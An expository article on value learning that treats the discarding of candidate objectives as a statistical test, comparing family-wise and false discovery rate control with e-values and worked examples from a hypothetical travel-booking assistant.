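# Controlling the risk of ruling out the correct objective in value learning

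## Learning what people want by discarding candidate objectives

Value learning studies systems that infer an objective from evidence people provide, such as choices between options, demonstrations of a task or answers to questions, instead of being given the objective. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses how one might build such a system. Soares starts from the worry that a very capable machine would do what its program specifies, which might be a poor match for what people meant. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites the report when describing this broad challenge.

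A designer can write down the whole objective for chess. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), assigns 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one, and 0 to everything else. Outside such games there are too many situations to list, and whatever the list omits can go badly wrong. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and forgot about food. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives a less extreme example, in which Alice writes a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, for a robot that should reach a pot of gold and prefer dirt paths. She doesn't think of lava, so her function ignores it, and the robot later drives into some.

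A function that also penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in every environment Alice considered. More generally, as *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) notes, many different values can generate the same behaviour. A learner therefore begins with many candidate objectives, each a possible account of what the human wants, precise enough to predict the human's answers or behaviour. The true objective is the candidate that describes what the human wants, if the list contains one. Much of the learning consists of discarding the others.

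### A human model and 1,000 candidates

Using a person's answer as evidence for or against a candidate objective requires a human model, which is an assumption about how objectives relate to behaviour. Van Roy describes the most common one, the logit model, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017. If a candidate assigns total rewards R(A) and R(B) to two options, the model assumes that a person with that objective picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))). This means people usually pick the option they prefer, but make more mistakes when the rewards are close.

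Suppose an assistant that books travel has 1,000 candidate objectives, one of which is true. On each A-or-B question it asks, each candidate favours one option and predicts that the person will pick it with probability 0.7, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.85 in the logit model. The person's mistakes are independent across questions. The example assumes that this model of the person is right. Real people may not behave this way, and *I Know What You Meant* (2020) shows that a wrong human model can leave a robot completely confident in the wrong reward.

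A candidate's likelihood is the probability it assigned to the observed answers. Each answer that matches its prediction multiplies the likelihood by 0.7, and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.3. Ten answers with seven matches give about 0.002, which means little by itself. The informative quantity is the likelihood ratio, one candidate's likelihood divided by another's. An answer changes this ratio only when the two candidates favour different options, in which case it multiplies or divides the ratio by 7/3.

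Taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum. With natural logarithms, the unit of evidence is the nat, which corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72. When a wrong candidate disagrees with the true one on a question, the answer gives ln(7/3), or about 0.85 nats, of evidence against the wrong candidate with probability 0.7, and the same amount in its favour with probability 0.3. The average is 0.4 ln(7/3), or about 0.34 nats, against the wrong candidate, so the evidence against it tends to grow with more such questions.

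### Four ways of discarding

The most direct method is to delete candidate objectives explicitly. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, keep an upper and a lower bound on the reward of each action in each situation. They ask whether a particular reward is at least the midpoint of its interval, and either answer deletes half of the interval. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes a related method called volume removal, which picks the question that will remove the most from the space of possible reward functions.

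Deleting a candidate because of a single answer is sound if the answers are right. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work, but even rare errors matter. On their random test problems, the best method needed just under 100 questions on average to find an optimal policy. If one answer in a hundred were wrong, the chance of deleting the true reward within 100 questions would be 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. (They do not report this figure; it follows from the halving rule.) The risk would be much higher for the travel assistant. If it deleted every candidate that an answer contradicted, the true objective would have a 0.7^10 chance, under 3%, of surviving ten questions.

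A Bayesian learner keeps every candidate and gives each one a probability. After each answer, it uses Bayes' rule to update that probability in proportion to the old probability times the likelihood of the answer under that candidate. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) does this for the weights in a reward function after each pairwise comparison. In the travel example, no probability ever reaches zero, but a candidate with a probability of one in a million has almost no influence on an average over candidates, so for most decisions the effect is the same as discarding it.

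Learners that overreact to evidence rule out hypotheses too soon. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether language models follow Bayes' rule when they revise stated beliefs. With their reasoning modes off, the models did not, and the probability they gave to the true hypothesis fell more than 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian learner. Turning reasoning on closed most of the gap. Filbry and colleagues point out that a model that puts all its probability on one hypothesis after a single experiment may get lucky, but over many runs it will sometimes rule out the true hypothesis.

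Many practical systems keep only the best fit. The usual method, given in Van Roy's notes, is to adjust the parameters of a reward function to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) contrasts this with methods that keep a whole distribution, so that the robot can take all of it into account when it acts. Keeping only the best fit can discard the true objective when data are scarce. Suppose that the 999 wrong travel candidates favour options at random. After only ten questions, the true objective has matched seven answers on average. A random candidate matches eight or more with probability 56/1,024, so about 55 wrong candidates fit better than a true one with seven matches, and the best fit is almost certainly wrong.

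The fourth method, *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), keeps a short list of hypotheses about a user, or about the hidden item in a game of 20 Questions. A language model proposes the hypotheses, and the system rejects any under which some observed answer has a likelihood below a preset threshold. With GPT-4o guessing animals, the full method succeeded 93% of the time, and a version without this filter succeeded 25% of the time. Choudhury and colleagues chose the threshold as a compromise between strictness and tolerance of model error, without tying it to a probability of rejecting the truth. The system also checks each new proposal against the whole history, so a true hypothesis that fails on one odd answer will normally keep failing.

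A threshold on single answers would not help the travel assistant. If the threshold is above 0.3, the assistant deletes a candidate at the first mismatch, and if it is 0.3 or lower, the assistant never deletes any. A usable rule has to add up evidence across answers.

### Discarding as a statistical test

In statistics, a null hypothesis is a claim that a test tries to reject. Here, each candidate's null hypothesis is that the person's answers come from this objective, through this human model. Discarding the candidate means rejecting that hypothesis.

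The learner can err by discarding the true objective, which is a wrongful elimination (a type I error), or by keeping a false candidate (a type II error). The symbol δ denotes the permitted probability of wrongful elimination, which statisticians usually write as α.

With many candidates there are many tests, and one has to say which error rate to limit. Let D be the set of candidates that the learner discards and N the set of candidates whose null hypotheses are true. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define the two standard rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection:

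FWER = P(D and N have a member in common).

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections:

FDR = expected value of (number of members of D that are in N) / (number of members of D),

where 0/0 counts as 0, so that a learner that rejects nothing has made no false discovery. If the list contains the true objective, and no other candidate predicts the same answers, then N has exactly one member and the FWER is simply the probability of wrongful elimination.

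### E-values and Markov's inequality

To hold an error rate at δ, a learner needs a measure of evidence with a known relation to probability. The e-value is one. It is a number E, computed from the data, that is never negative and satisfies

expected value of E ≤ 1 if the tested hypothesis is true.

In *E-values as statistical evidence*, Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) explain an e-value as a bet. A sceptic pays one dollar for a ticket that will pay E dollars once the data are in. If the hypothesis is true, the sceptic cannot expect a profit, however the ticket is designed. A large payout is therefore evidence against the hypothesis, but a small one is not necessarily evidence for it, because the bet may have been a poor one. For the same reason, surviving a test does not confirm a candidate objective.

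Likelihood ratios are e-values. Let p(x) be the probability that the tested candidate assigns to a set of answers x, and q(x) the probability under some rival. If the tested candidate is true, the expected value of q(x)/p(x) is the sum over all x of p(x) · q(x)/p(x). This simplifies to the sum of q(x), which is 1. The rival does not have to be true. In the travel example, if the candidate is true and the rival disagrees with it on a question, the ratio for that question is 7/3 with probability 0.3 and 3/7 with probability 0.7, so its mean is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.

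The guarantee then comes from Markov's inequality, and Ramdas and Wang's proof of it is short. Let I equal 1 when E ≥ 1/δ, and 0 otherwise. Then I ≤ δE in every case: when I is 1, δE is at least 1, and when I is 0, δE is at least 0. Take expected values on both sides under the hypothesis that the tested candidate is true:

P(E ≥ 1/δ) ≤ δ · (expected value of E) ≤ δ.

If a learner discards a candidate objective only when the e-value against it reaches 1/δ, the probability of wrongly discarding that candidate is at most δ. For δ = 0.05, the threshold is an e-value of 20, which is about 3 nats on a log scale.

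For example, two travel candidates, one true and one wrong, disagree on ten questions, and each is tested against the other. If one candidate has three more matches than its rival, the ratio is (7/3)^3, about 12.7, which is not enough to discard the rival. A lead of four gives 29.6, which is enough, and with ten questions this requires a score of at least 7 to 3. Under the binomial distribution, there is a 65% chance of discarding the wrong candidate and a 1.1% chance of discarding the true one; otherwise both survive. The 1.1% is well under the permitted 5% because Markov's inequality holds for every e-value and is usually loose for a particular one.

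This bound covers one candidate, one rival and a number of questions fixed in advance. An e-process, which is an e-value updated as data arrive, stays valid at any stopping time. The bound does not limit how often a false candidate survives, which depends on the choice of rival and on how many of the questions distinguish the candidate from its rival.

### Why the two errors are not equally bad

What an elimination costs depends on what the system does with the surviving set, the candidates not yet eliminated. A cautious system can use the worst-case choice: take the action whose lowest value across the surviving set is highest. If V_i(a) is the value of action a under candidate i, and S is the surviving set, the system picks the a that maximises

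min over i in S of V_i(a).

Regan and Boutilier give the same rule under its usual name, maximin. Suppose that the travel assistant is down to three candidates and two actions, with made-up values:

| Action | Wants a low price | Wants a short journey | Wants a night's sleep | Lowest value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overnight flight | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Day train | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Under the worst-case rule, the assistant books the train. If the person wants a night's sleep and that candidate is still in the set, the person gets 6. If the assistant has wrongly eliminated that candidate, the flight's lowest value becomes 8, so the assistant books the flight and the person gets 0. If the person instead wants a low price and the other two candidates are still in the set unnecessarily, the person gets 5 rather than 9, which is still above the 4 that the rule guaranteed.

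This pattern is general because, by definition, the true value of any action is at least the minimum over S as long as S contains the true objective. Incorrect objectives left in S can lower that minimum, but it remains a valid lower bound. Once the true objective is discarded, the minimum no longer guarantees anything about what the person will get, and it may even rise, as it did here from 4 to 8.

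The two errors also differ in how easily they can be corrected. Later evidence can still rule out a wrong objective that was kept, but a correct objective that was discarded stays discarded unless the system keeps a record of it and reconsiders it. Discarding the correct objective also makes later questions less useful, because a learner that picks questions to separate its remaining candidates has no reason to ask the one that would expose the mistake. Filbry and colleagues make the related point that errors in belief carry over into the choice of later experiments.

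They also build the asymmetry into their measure of error, reasoning that discarding a still-valid hypothesis early is arguably worse than being slow to drop an invalid one. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over hypotheses of (correct probability) · ln(correct probability / stated probability). For example, in a two-hypothesis case that is not from their paper, if the correct probability of one hypothesis is 10% and the learner states one in a million, the divergence is about 1.06 nats. If the correct probability is one in a million and the learner states 10%, the divergence is about 0.11 nats.

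False survivors can still do harm. If one surviving candidate rates every action as terrible, the worst-case criterion can leave almost no basis for choosing between actions. Regan and Boutilier call maximin policies conservative and prefer minimax regret, which minimises the largest possible shortfall from the best policy. But often false survivors do not matter. Regan and Boutilier's best method asked questions whose answers could change the decision, and it found an optimal policy even though the reward intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length when it finished. Wrongly eliminating the true objective may also do little harm if a very similar one survives.

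## Testing a fixed batch of answers under family-wise error control

The simplest way to limit wrongful elimination is to collect a fixed number of answers and then test every candidate once. Classical tests use a p-value instead of an e-value. If a hypothesis is true, the probability that its p-value is at most u is no greater than u, for any u between 0 and 1. A learner that rejects a hypothesis whenever its p-value is 0.05 or less will therefore reject a true one at most 5% of the time.

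For the travel assistant, the p-value comes from counting matches. If a candidate is true, each answer matches its prediction with probability 0.7, so its matches in a batch of 17 answers follow a binomial distribution with mean 11.9. The p-value is the probability of getting that few matches or fewer. Suppose for the moment that the list has only four candidates, with made-up match counts:

| Candidate | Matches out of 17 | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold |
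| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants a low price | 6 | 0.0032 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Wants few changes | 7 | 0.0127 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 |
| Wants a short journey | 8 | 0.0403 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| Wants a night's sleep | 12 | 0.61 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |

### Bonferroni, Holm and closed testing

Bonferroni's correction divides δ by the number of tests. With δ = 0.05 and four candidates, the threshold is 0.0125, so the assistant discards "low price" and only just keeps "few changes". At most four of the hypotheses are true, and each true one is rejected with probability at most 0.0125, so these probabilities add up to at most 0.05. The probability of at least one false rejection can't exceed that sum, however the tests depend on each other. This matters here because the assistant tests every candidate on the same 17 answers.

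Holm's procedure goes through the p-values from smallest to largest, comparing the first with δ/4, the second with δ/3, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The assistant now discards "few changes" as well, since 0.0127 is below δ/3 = 0.0167, but stops at "short journey", since 0.0403 is above δ/2 = 0.025.

Goeman and Solari (2010), in *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control*, prove a general theorem that covers Holm's procedure. The argument starts just before the first false rejection, when only false hypotheses have been rejected. All the true ones, say k of them, therefore remain, and the threshold is at most δ/k. A false rejection then requires at least one of the k true hypotheses to have a p-value of δ/k or less, which has probability at most δ by Bonferroni's argument.

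Closed testing also tests combinations of hypotheses. A combination is the claim that all its members are true. To reject "few changes", the assistant must reject every combination that includes it: the hypothesis alone, its three pairs, its three triples and all four together. It may test each combination with any test whose error probability is at most δ, such as Bonferroni's correction applied within the combination. With Bonferroni's correction, the assistant rejects all of these combinations, and so rejects "few changes". It can't reject "short journey", because the smaller p-value in its pair with "night's sleep" is 0.0403, above the pair's threshold of 0.025. The outcome is the same as Holm's.

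Goeman and Solari's proof for closed testing is also short. The assistant can reject a true hypothesis only if it first rejects the combination of all the true hypotheses. That combination is itself true, so the assistant rejects it with probability at most δ.

### One true objective needs no correction

The pair that kept "short journey" from being discarded is impossible. For it to be true, the same answers would have to come both from wanting a short journey and from wanting a night's sleep, but these objectives predict different probabilities for those answers. *Principles in harmony* (Brannath and Kluge, 2026) counts an impossible combination as rejected from the start in closed testing. When every combination of two or more candidates is impossible, the assistant only has to test each candidate alone, at the full δ. It can now discard "short journey" too, because 0.0403 is below 0.05.

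The same conclusion follows from the definition of the FWER. When exactly one candidate is true, the FWER is the probability of eliminating it. Testing each candidate at δ keeps that probability at or below δ, however many false candidates the learner also tests. With 1,000 candidates, 999 of the tests cannot produce a false rejection. Statisticians call this the partitioning principle. *Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle* (2017) explains that it works because at most one of several disjoint hypotheses is true. If two candidates predict the same answers, they are both true or both false, but they also have the same p-value and are discarded together, so the bound still holds.

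None of these works discusses value learning. The application to candidate objectives and the figures for the travel assistant are derived here from their results.

The correction would have required many more answers. If a single wrong candidate disagrees with the true objective on every question in a batch, it matches each answer with probability 0.3. The smallest batch that removes it with 95% power (probability of rejecting a false hypothesis) at δ = 0.05 has 17 answers. The assistant discards any candidate with eight matches or fewer, so it discards the true objective with probability 4.0% and the wrong candidate with probability 96.0%. With 15 answers, both error rates are 5.001%, just above the 5% limit.

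With Bonferroni's correction over 1,000 candidates, the threshold falls to 0.00005 and the smallest batch is 47 answers. The assistant then discards any candidate with 19 or fewer matches. This rule removes the wrong candidate with probability 95.4% and the true one with probability 0.0025%. The correction therefore nearly triples the number of answers and protects the true candidate more strongly than required.

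Real batches would have to be larger. The assistant does not know which objective is true, so it cannot pick only the questions on which a given wrong candidate disagrees with the true one. A wrong candidate that agrees with the true one on half the questions matches half of all answers, which is harder to distinguish from the true objective's 70%. A normal approximation with a correction for skew puts the required batch size at about 65 answers without the Bonferroni correction and about 180 with it.

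### How pairwise comparisons bring the correction back

The argument works only if the whole test of each candidate has error probability δ. Counting a candidate's matches meets this condition because it doesn't involve any rival. Many learners instead compare candidates in pairs and discard a candidate as soon as any rival beats it.

*Where Does the Union Bound Go?* (De Heide, 2026) explains what goes wrong, using the search for the best of K options, such as medical treatments, from noisy observations. Exactly one statement of the form "option i is best" is true, yet proofs in this field divide δ by K − 1. The statement means that i beats each of its K − 1 competitors, so a learner that rejects it as soon as one comparison goes against i can wrongly reject the true statement in K − 1 ways. Dividing δ by K − 1 corrects for these comparisons within the test of the one true hypothesis.

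This would work badly for the travel assistant. Suppose it compares the true objective with each of 999 rivals on 17 questions where the two disagree, and discards the true objective if it matches eight or fewer of the answers. Each comparison has a 4.0% chance of error, so on average about 40 will go wrong, and a single error is enough to discard the true objective. Dividing δ by 999 restores the guarantee, but each pair then needs 47 questions on which it disagrees. For a rival that disagrees half the time, this requires a batch of about 94 questions, compared with about 65 for the match count. De Heide points out that a joint test of the whole statement can sometimes avoid correcting for each competitor.

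### When several hypotheses can be true at once

A correction is needed when a family contains several true hypotheses and losing any of them would be an error. This can happen when, for example, the null hypothesis is "this objective is good enough" instead of "this objective produced the answers", so that several candidates can be acceptable. With five acceptable candidates, testing each at δ only guarantees that the probability of losing at least one is below 5δ. If the system needs just one acceptable candidate to survive, testing each at δ is enough, because losing all five requires losing any particular one. Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential model confidence sets*, likewise distinguish between covering each of the best models separately and covering all of them at once.

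A family of tests can also contain several true hypotheses when an assistant serves many people. Each person has a true objective, so the family of tests for 20 people contains 20 true hypotheses. If the assistant tests each person's candidates at δ = 0.05 and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one person loses their true objective is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Bonferroni's correction reduces this to at most 5% by lowering the threshold to 0.0025, which raises the smallest batch from 17 discriminating answers per person to 30. The same holds if the system splits one person's values into 20 components, such as price, privacy and comfort, and tests a separate list of candidates for each.

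Repeated deployment has the same effect. An assistant that runs the 5% procedure for 1,000 customers may wrongly eliminate the true objective for up to 50 of them on average. A company that wants at most a 5% chance of even one such failure needs a threshold of 0.00005 for each customer, which again requires 47 answers. Dividing by 1,000 is appropriate here, although it is wasteful when the 1,000 are candidate objectives rather than customers. The company might accept the 50 failures if each harms only the customer concerned, but if one failure could harm everybody, it has to set the threshold according to the number of deployments.

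All of this assumes that the list contains the true objective and that the human model is right. If no candidate on the list is true, there is no true hypothesis to reject by mistake, so the FWER is zero even if the learner discards everything. The match count gives some warning of this. When the assumptions hold, the surviving set is empty with probability at most δ, because it can be empty only if the true objective was discarded. An empty set is therefore evidence against the list or the human model.

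### Testing again after every answer

The 4.0% error rate holds for a single test after the seventeenth answer, so the assistant may not choose when to test. It may still choose its questions as it goes along, because in this example the true objective matches each answer with probability 0.7, whatever the question.

Suppose that it computes the p-values after every answer and discards a candidate the first time its p-value is 0.05 or less. Three mismatches in the first three answers are already enough, and this happens to the true objective with probability 0.3^3, or 2.7%. Counting the sequences of matches and mismatches that reach the threshold for the first time at each later answer gives the total:

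| Answers so far | Probability of having discarded the true objective |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 7.7% |
| 17 | 10.0% |
| 20 | 11.2% |

After 17 answers, the error rate is twice the intended limit. In 6% of runs, the assistant has discarded the true objective even though it would have passed the single test at the end. Later answers would have reversed the rejection, but the assistant no longer considers discarded candidates.

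The error keeps growing with more answers. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reproduces figures that Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 for a similar case, in which researchers compare two treatments on matched pairs and run a 5% test after each pair. The false-positive rate is 10.7% after 20 pairs, 17.1% after 50 and 22.7% after 100. For normally distributed measurements, *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) gives 53% after 1,000 tests and 100% in the limit. A learner that keeps testing this way indefinitely will eventually discard the true objective.

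If the number of tests is fixed in advance, a lower threshold for each test can control the overall error. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a case with ten tests in which a threshold of 1.07% keeps the overall error at 5%. An assistant that learns from its user indefinitely has no fixed number of tests, so it needs e-processes instead.

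### Learn-then-test and the opposite null hypothesis

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) presents a well-known machine learning method that applies family-wise error control to a list of candidates, but rejecting a hypothesis in this method approves a candidate instead of ruling it out. The method starts with a trained model and a list of settings for it, such as the score above which the model reports that an image contains a dog. Each setting has a risk, which is its average loss on new cases, and the user chooses the highest acceptable risk. The null hypothesis for each setting is that its risk is above this limit, so rejecting it certifies the setting as reliable.

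The method computes a p-value for each setting from fresh data and applies any procedure that controls the family-wise error rate at δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that passes meets the limit. The user can pick whichever passing setting performs best, even when comparing them on the same data. If no setting passes, the method returns none.

Here any number of settings may be unreliable, so many null hypotheses can be true at once and correction is in general unavoidable. De Heide describes the same reversal in her problem, where "option i is not best" is true of K − 1 options. Angelopoulos and colleagues make the correction less conservative with fixed-sequence testing, in which the user orders the settings in advance, tests each at the full δ and stops at the first failure. A false certification then requires the first unreliable setting in the order to pass, which has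 probability at most δ.

*Adaptive Learn-then-Test* (Zecchin, Park and Simeone, 2024; published at ICML 2025) replaces the fixed batch with e-processes, so that early results can decide which setting to test next and when to stop. In an experiment on 20 control policies for a simulated running robot, with δ = 0.1 and 5,000 rounds of testing, picking policies at random found 32% of the reliable ones on average, while mostly picking those with the strongest evidence so far found 85%. In a second experiment, on written instructions for a language model, the adaptive version found half of the reliable instructions within 1,000 rounds, while random testing found less than a tenth.

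Both versions guard against trusting something unreliable, but neither limits the probability of leaving out something good. With too little data, they certify nothing, whereas an elimination test discards nothing.

Suppose the assistant certifies one of the four travel candidates only if the data show that it mispredicts at most 40% of the person's answers to questions drawn at random. The true objective mispredicts 30%, so it should be certified. "Night's sleep" had five mismatches in 17 answers. A candidate with a 40% error rate would have five or fewer mismatches 26% of the time, so the assistant cannot certify "night's sleep", although it easily survived elimination. With Bonferroni's correction over four candidates, certification requires two mismatches or fewer, which the true objective would achieve only 7.7% of the time. An assistant that discarded every candidate it could not certify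 would therefore lose the true objective in 92% of cases, while still meeting its limit on false certificates.

Certification suits a system that will choose one objective and act on it, since the danger is choosing a bad one. But it limits only average risk, so a certified candidate may still be wrong about the few questions that concern irreversible harm. The worst-case choice needs the guarantee that the true objective survives, because its lower bound depends on that. A system could use both guarantees by proposing actions that score well under certified candidates and vetoing any that would be disastrous under some surviving candidate. If each procedure has error probability δ, both guarantees hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

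## Why false discovery rate control does not protect a single true objective

Family-wise control treats any false rejection as a failure. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that this is often too strict, because a false rejection does less damage among many correct ones than alone. They proposed limiting the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of rejections that are false. This is a sensible goal when each rejection is a separate finding. But when a learner is looking for one true objective, the only error that matters is rejecting that objective, and the false share can be small even then if many other rejections are correct.

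### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and e-BH

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) sorts the p-values of m hypotheses from smallest to largest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kδ/m, and rejects the hypotheses with the k smallest p-values. If the p-values are independent, the false discovery rate is at most δ times the share of hypotheses that are true.

Benjamini and Hochberg's example is a trial of two heart attack treatments with 15 comparisons. The p-value for mortality was 0.0095, the fourth smallest. Bonferroni, with a threshold of 0.0033, rejects only the three hypotheses with smaller p-values. BH's threshold for the fourth smallest p-value is 4 × 0.05/15, or 0.0133, so BH also rejects the hypothesis that mortality was equal.

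*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) introduced a version called e-BH, which compares the k-th largest e-value with m/(kδ). The table applies both procedures to the four travel candidates and their 17 answers, with δ = 0.05. Each e-value is the likelihood ratio against the candidate from a rival that always favours the opposite option.

| Candidate | p-value | BH threshold | e-value | e-BH threshold |
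| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants a low price | 0.0032 | 0.0125 | 69.2 | 80 |
| Wants few changes | 0.0127 | 0.025 | 12.7 | 40 |
| Wants a short journey | 0.0403 | 0.0375 | 2.3 | 26.7 |
| Wants a night's sleep | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 20 |

BH discards "low price" and "few changes", while e-BH discards nothing. e-BH is more cautious here, but it needs no assumption about how the e-values depend on each other. If it rejects r hypotheses, each has an e-value E of at least m/(rδ), so 1/r ≤ δE/m. Each true hypothesis among them therefore adds at most δE/m to the share of rejections that are false. Summing these and taking expected values gives an FDR of at most δ times the share of all hypotheses that are true. BH needs independence or a form of positive dependence for its general guarantee, and candidates tested on the same answers may have neither.

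### A rule that discards the truth every time

Suppose exactly one of the travel assistant's 1,000 candidates is true, and the assistant discards all 1,000 without asking a question. One rejection in 1,000 is false, so the FDR is 0.1%, well below 5%, even though the probability of wrongful elimination is 100%.

If the assistant discards r candidates and the true objective is one of them, the share of discards that are false is 1/r, which is at most 5% when r is 20 or more. If the true objective is only ever discarded in a batch of r, a 5% limit on the FDR allows it to be discarded with probability up to 5% times r, which is 15% for batches of three and 100% for batches of 20. These results follow from the definition of the FDR; none of the works discussed here applies FDR control to candidate objectives.

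BH's guarantee covers any number of true hypotheses, whereas discarding everything would fail badly if all 1,000 were true. But a learner that knows its list has only one true objective can exclude that case, so discarding everything still controls the FDR.

BH protects a single true objective, although FDR control alone doesn't guarantee this. Its largest threshold is δ, so it can discard the true objective only if that objective's p-value is δ or less, which has probability at most δ. Similarly, e-BH never discards a candidate with an e-value below 1/δ. But BH has no advantage over an uncorrected test at δ, which also protects a single true objective and discards every candidate that BH does, and sometimes more, as with "short journey" above.

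Some more powerful FDR procedures lose this protection. Storey's procedure, as Xu, Solari and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, estimates the share of true hypotheses and divides the BH thresholds by it. With a cut-off of 0.5, the estimate is

(1 + number of p-values above 0.5) / (0.5m).

For 1,000 candidates, the estimate is at most 5% if no more than 24 p-values are above 0.5. The last threshold is then at least 0.05/0.05 = 1, so the procedure rejects every candidate. The uncorrected test needed about 65 answers for candidates that agree with the truth half the time. After that many answers, fewer than one false candidate on average would have a p-value above 0.5, so the assistant would discard the true objective along with the rest, despite having good evidence for it.

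### Weights, lower levels and limits on large false shares

Weighting each candidate by the harm of losing it, and limiting the expected share of discarded weight that belongs to the true objective, does not restore family-wise control. Under a 5% limit, the learner can still discard everything unless the true objective has more than 5% of the total weight, and at most 19 candidates can have that much. A candidate with 10% of the weight could be lost with probability up to 50% if the learner always discards it together with all the others. Limiting the expected harm itself, without dividing by the total weight discarded, does restore family-wise control. If losing candidate i does harm w_i and the limit on expected harm is δ, the probability of wrongly eliminating that candidate is at most δ/w_i, so each candidate has its own error level.

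Lowering the FDR level also protects the true objective if the level is low enough. If the true objective is one of m candidates and is ruled out, it makes up at least 1/m of those ruled out, so the probability of losing it is at most m times the FDR. For 1,000 candidates, an FDR limit of 0.005% therefore gives family-wise control at 5%, while any limit of 0.1% or more still permits ruling out every candidate. At the 0.005% level, BH's largest threshold is 0.00005, the same as Bonferroni's, so BH needs at least as many answers as Bonferroni.

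False discovery exceedance control limits the probability that the share of rejections that are false exceeds some value γ. If γ is 10%, losing the true objective counts as a failure only when the learner discards fewer than ten candidates. Every loss counts, as in family-wise control, only when γ is below 1/m, where m is the number of candidates. Another relaxation limits the probability of two or more false rejections, which gives no protection when only one hypothesis is true. None of these weaker measures would replace the guarantee of Arnold and colleagues, which keeps every best model in the set at all times.

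### Where a small share of mistakes is acceptable

FDR control makes more sense when there are thousands of true answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI system on people's judgements, usually assumes a single reward function and treats disagreement as noise. But users' objectives can differ or conflict, as *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) points out. If a system learns a separate objective for each user, a mistake about one user's objective need not affect the others.

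Suppose a travel company has 10,000 users and starts each with the same default objective, a low price. The default is right for 8,000 of them. For each user, the null hypothesis is that the default describes that user. The company asks everyone 17 questions on which the default and the main alternative disagree. Answers match the default with probability 0.7 if it is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. When the company discards a default, it asks the user to choose another profile, and the user can restore the default at any time. The expected results at δ = 0.05 are:

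| Procedure | Discards the default at | Right defaults discarded | Wrong defaults discarded | False share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each user tested at 5% | 8 matches or fewer | 322 | 1,919 | 14.4% |
| BH | 6 or fewer | 26 | 1,550 | 1.6% |
| e-BH | 5 or fewer | 5 | 1,194 | 0.4% |
| Bonferroni | 2 or fewer | 0.008 | 155 | 0.005% |

BH stops at six matches. About 1,576 users have six or fewer, so the threshold there is 1,576 × 0.05/10,000, or 0.0079, and the p-value of 0.0032 is below it. At seven matches the p-value is 0.0127, which is above the threshold of 0.0095. Bonferroni almost never discards a right default, but it leaves about 1,845 users with a wrong one. BH leaves only 450, but 26 people have to restore a setting. That seems acceptable if restoring it is easy, but not if the company has already bought them a non-refundable ticket.

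Mistakes can also be concentrated in one group while the average stays within its limit. Xu, Solari and colleagues explain that controlling FDR over a whole set of findings does not guarantee control within parts of it, such as individual clusters in a brain scan. Similarly, a 5% limit across all users does not ensure a 5% limit among disabled users, or among decisions about privacy. A company that cares about those groups would need separate guarantees for them.

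The tests also assume that answers reveal what people want. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. If a user's answers are partly made up on the spot, a small p-value may be weak evidence about whether the default suits them.

### New users and adaptive questions

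A company that keeps gaining users doesn't know how many tests it will run. *e-GAI* (Zhang, Wei et al., 2025) reviews methods for this setting, beginning with alpha-investing (Foster and Stine, 2008). This method starts with an amount of permitted error, uses some on each test and adds more after each rejection. A successor called LORD++ keeps the sum of all test levels so far, divided by the number of rejections, at or below δ. With δ = 0.05, the levels can add up to 0.5 after ten rejections, whereas Bonferroni's correction would limit their sum to 0.05 regardless of the number of rejections. If rejections are rare, the remaining levels can become too small for the tests to detect anything, a problem known as α-death.

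LORD++ also needs independent or positively dependent p-values. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022) gives website experiments as a case with independent hypotheses, and contrasts them with medical trials in which several treatments share one control group. Tests of many social norms on the same group of annotators would be more like the medical trials. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues propose e-LORD, which requires only that each true hypothesis's e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier decisions. Its rule is that the sum of

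(test level) / (number of earlier rejections + 1)

must not exceed δ.

This rule would not protect a true objective in a single list of candidates. After 99 rejections, allocating 0.01 of the 0.05 budget gives a test level of 0.01 × 100 = 1. The learner could then discard the next candidate at an e-value of 1, which is no evidence against it.

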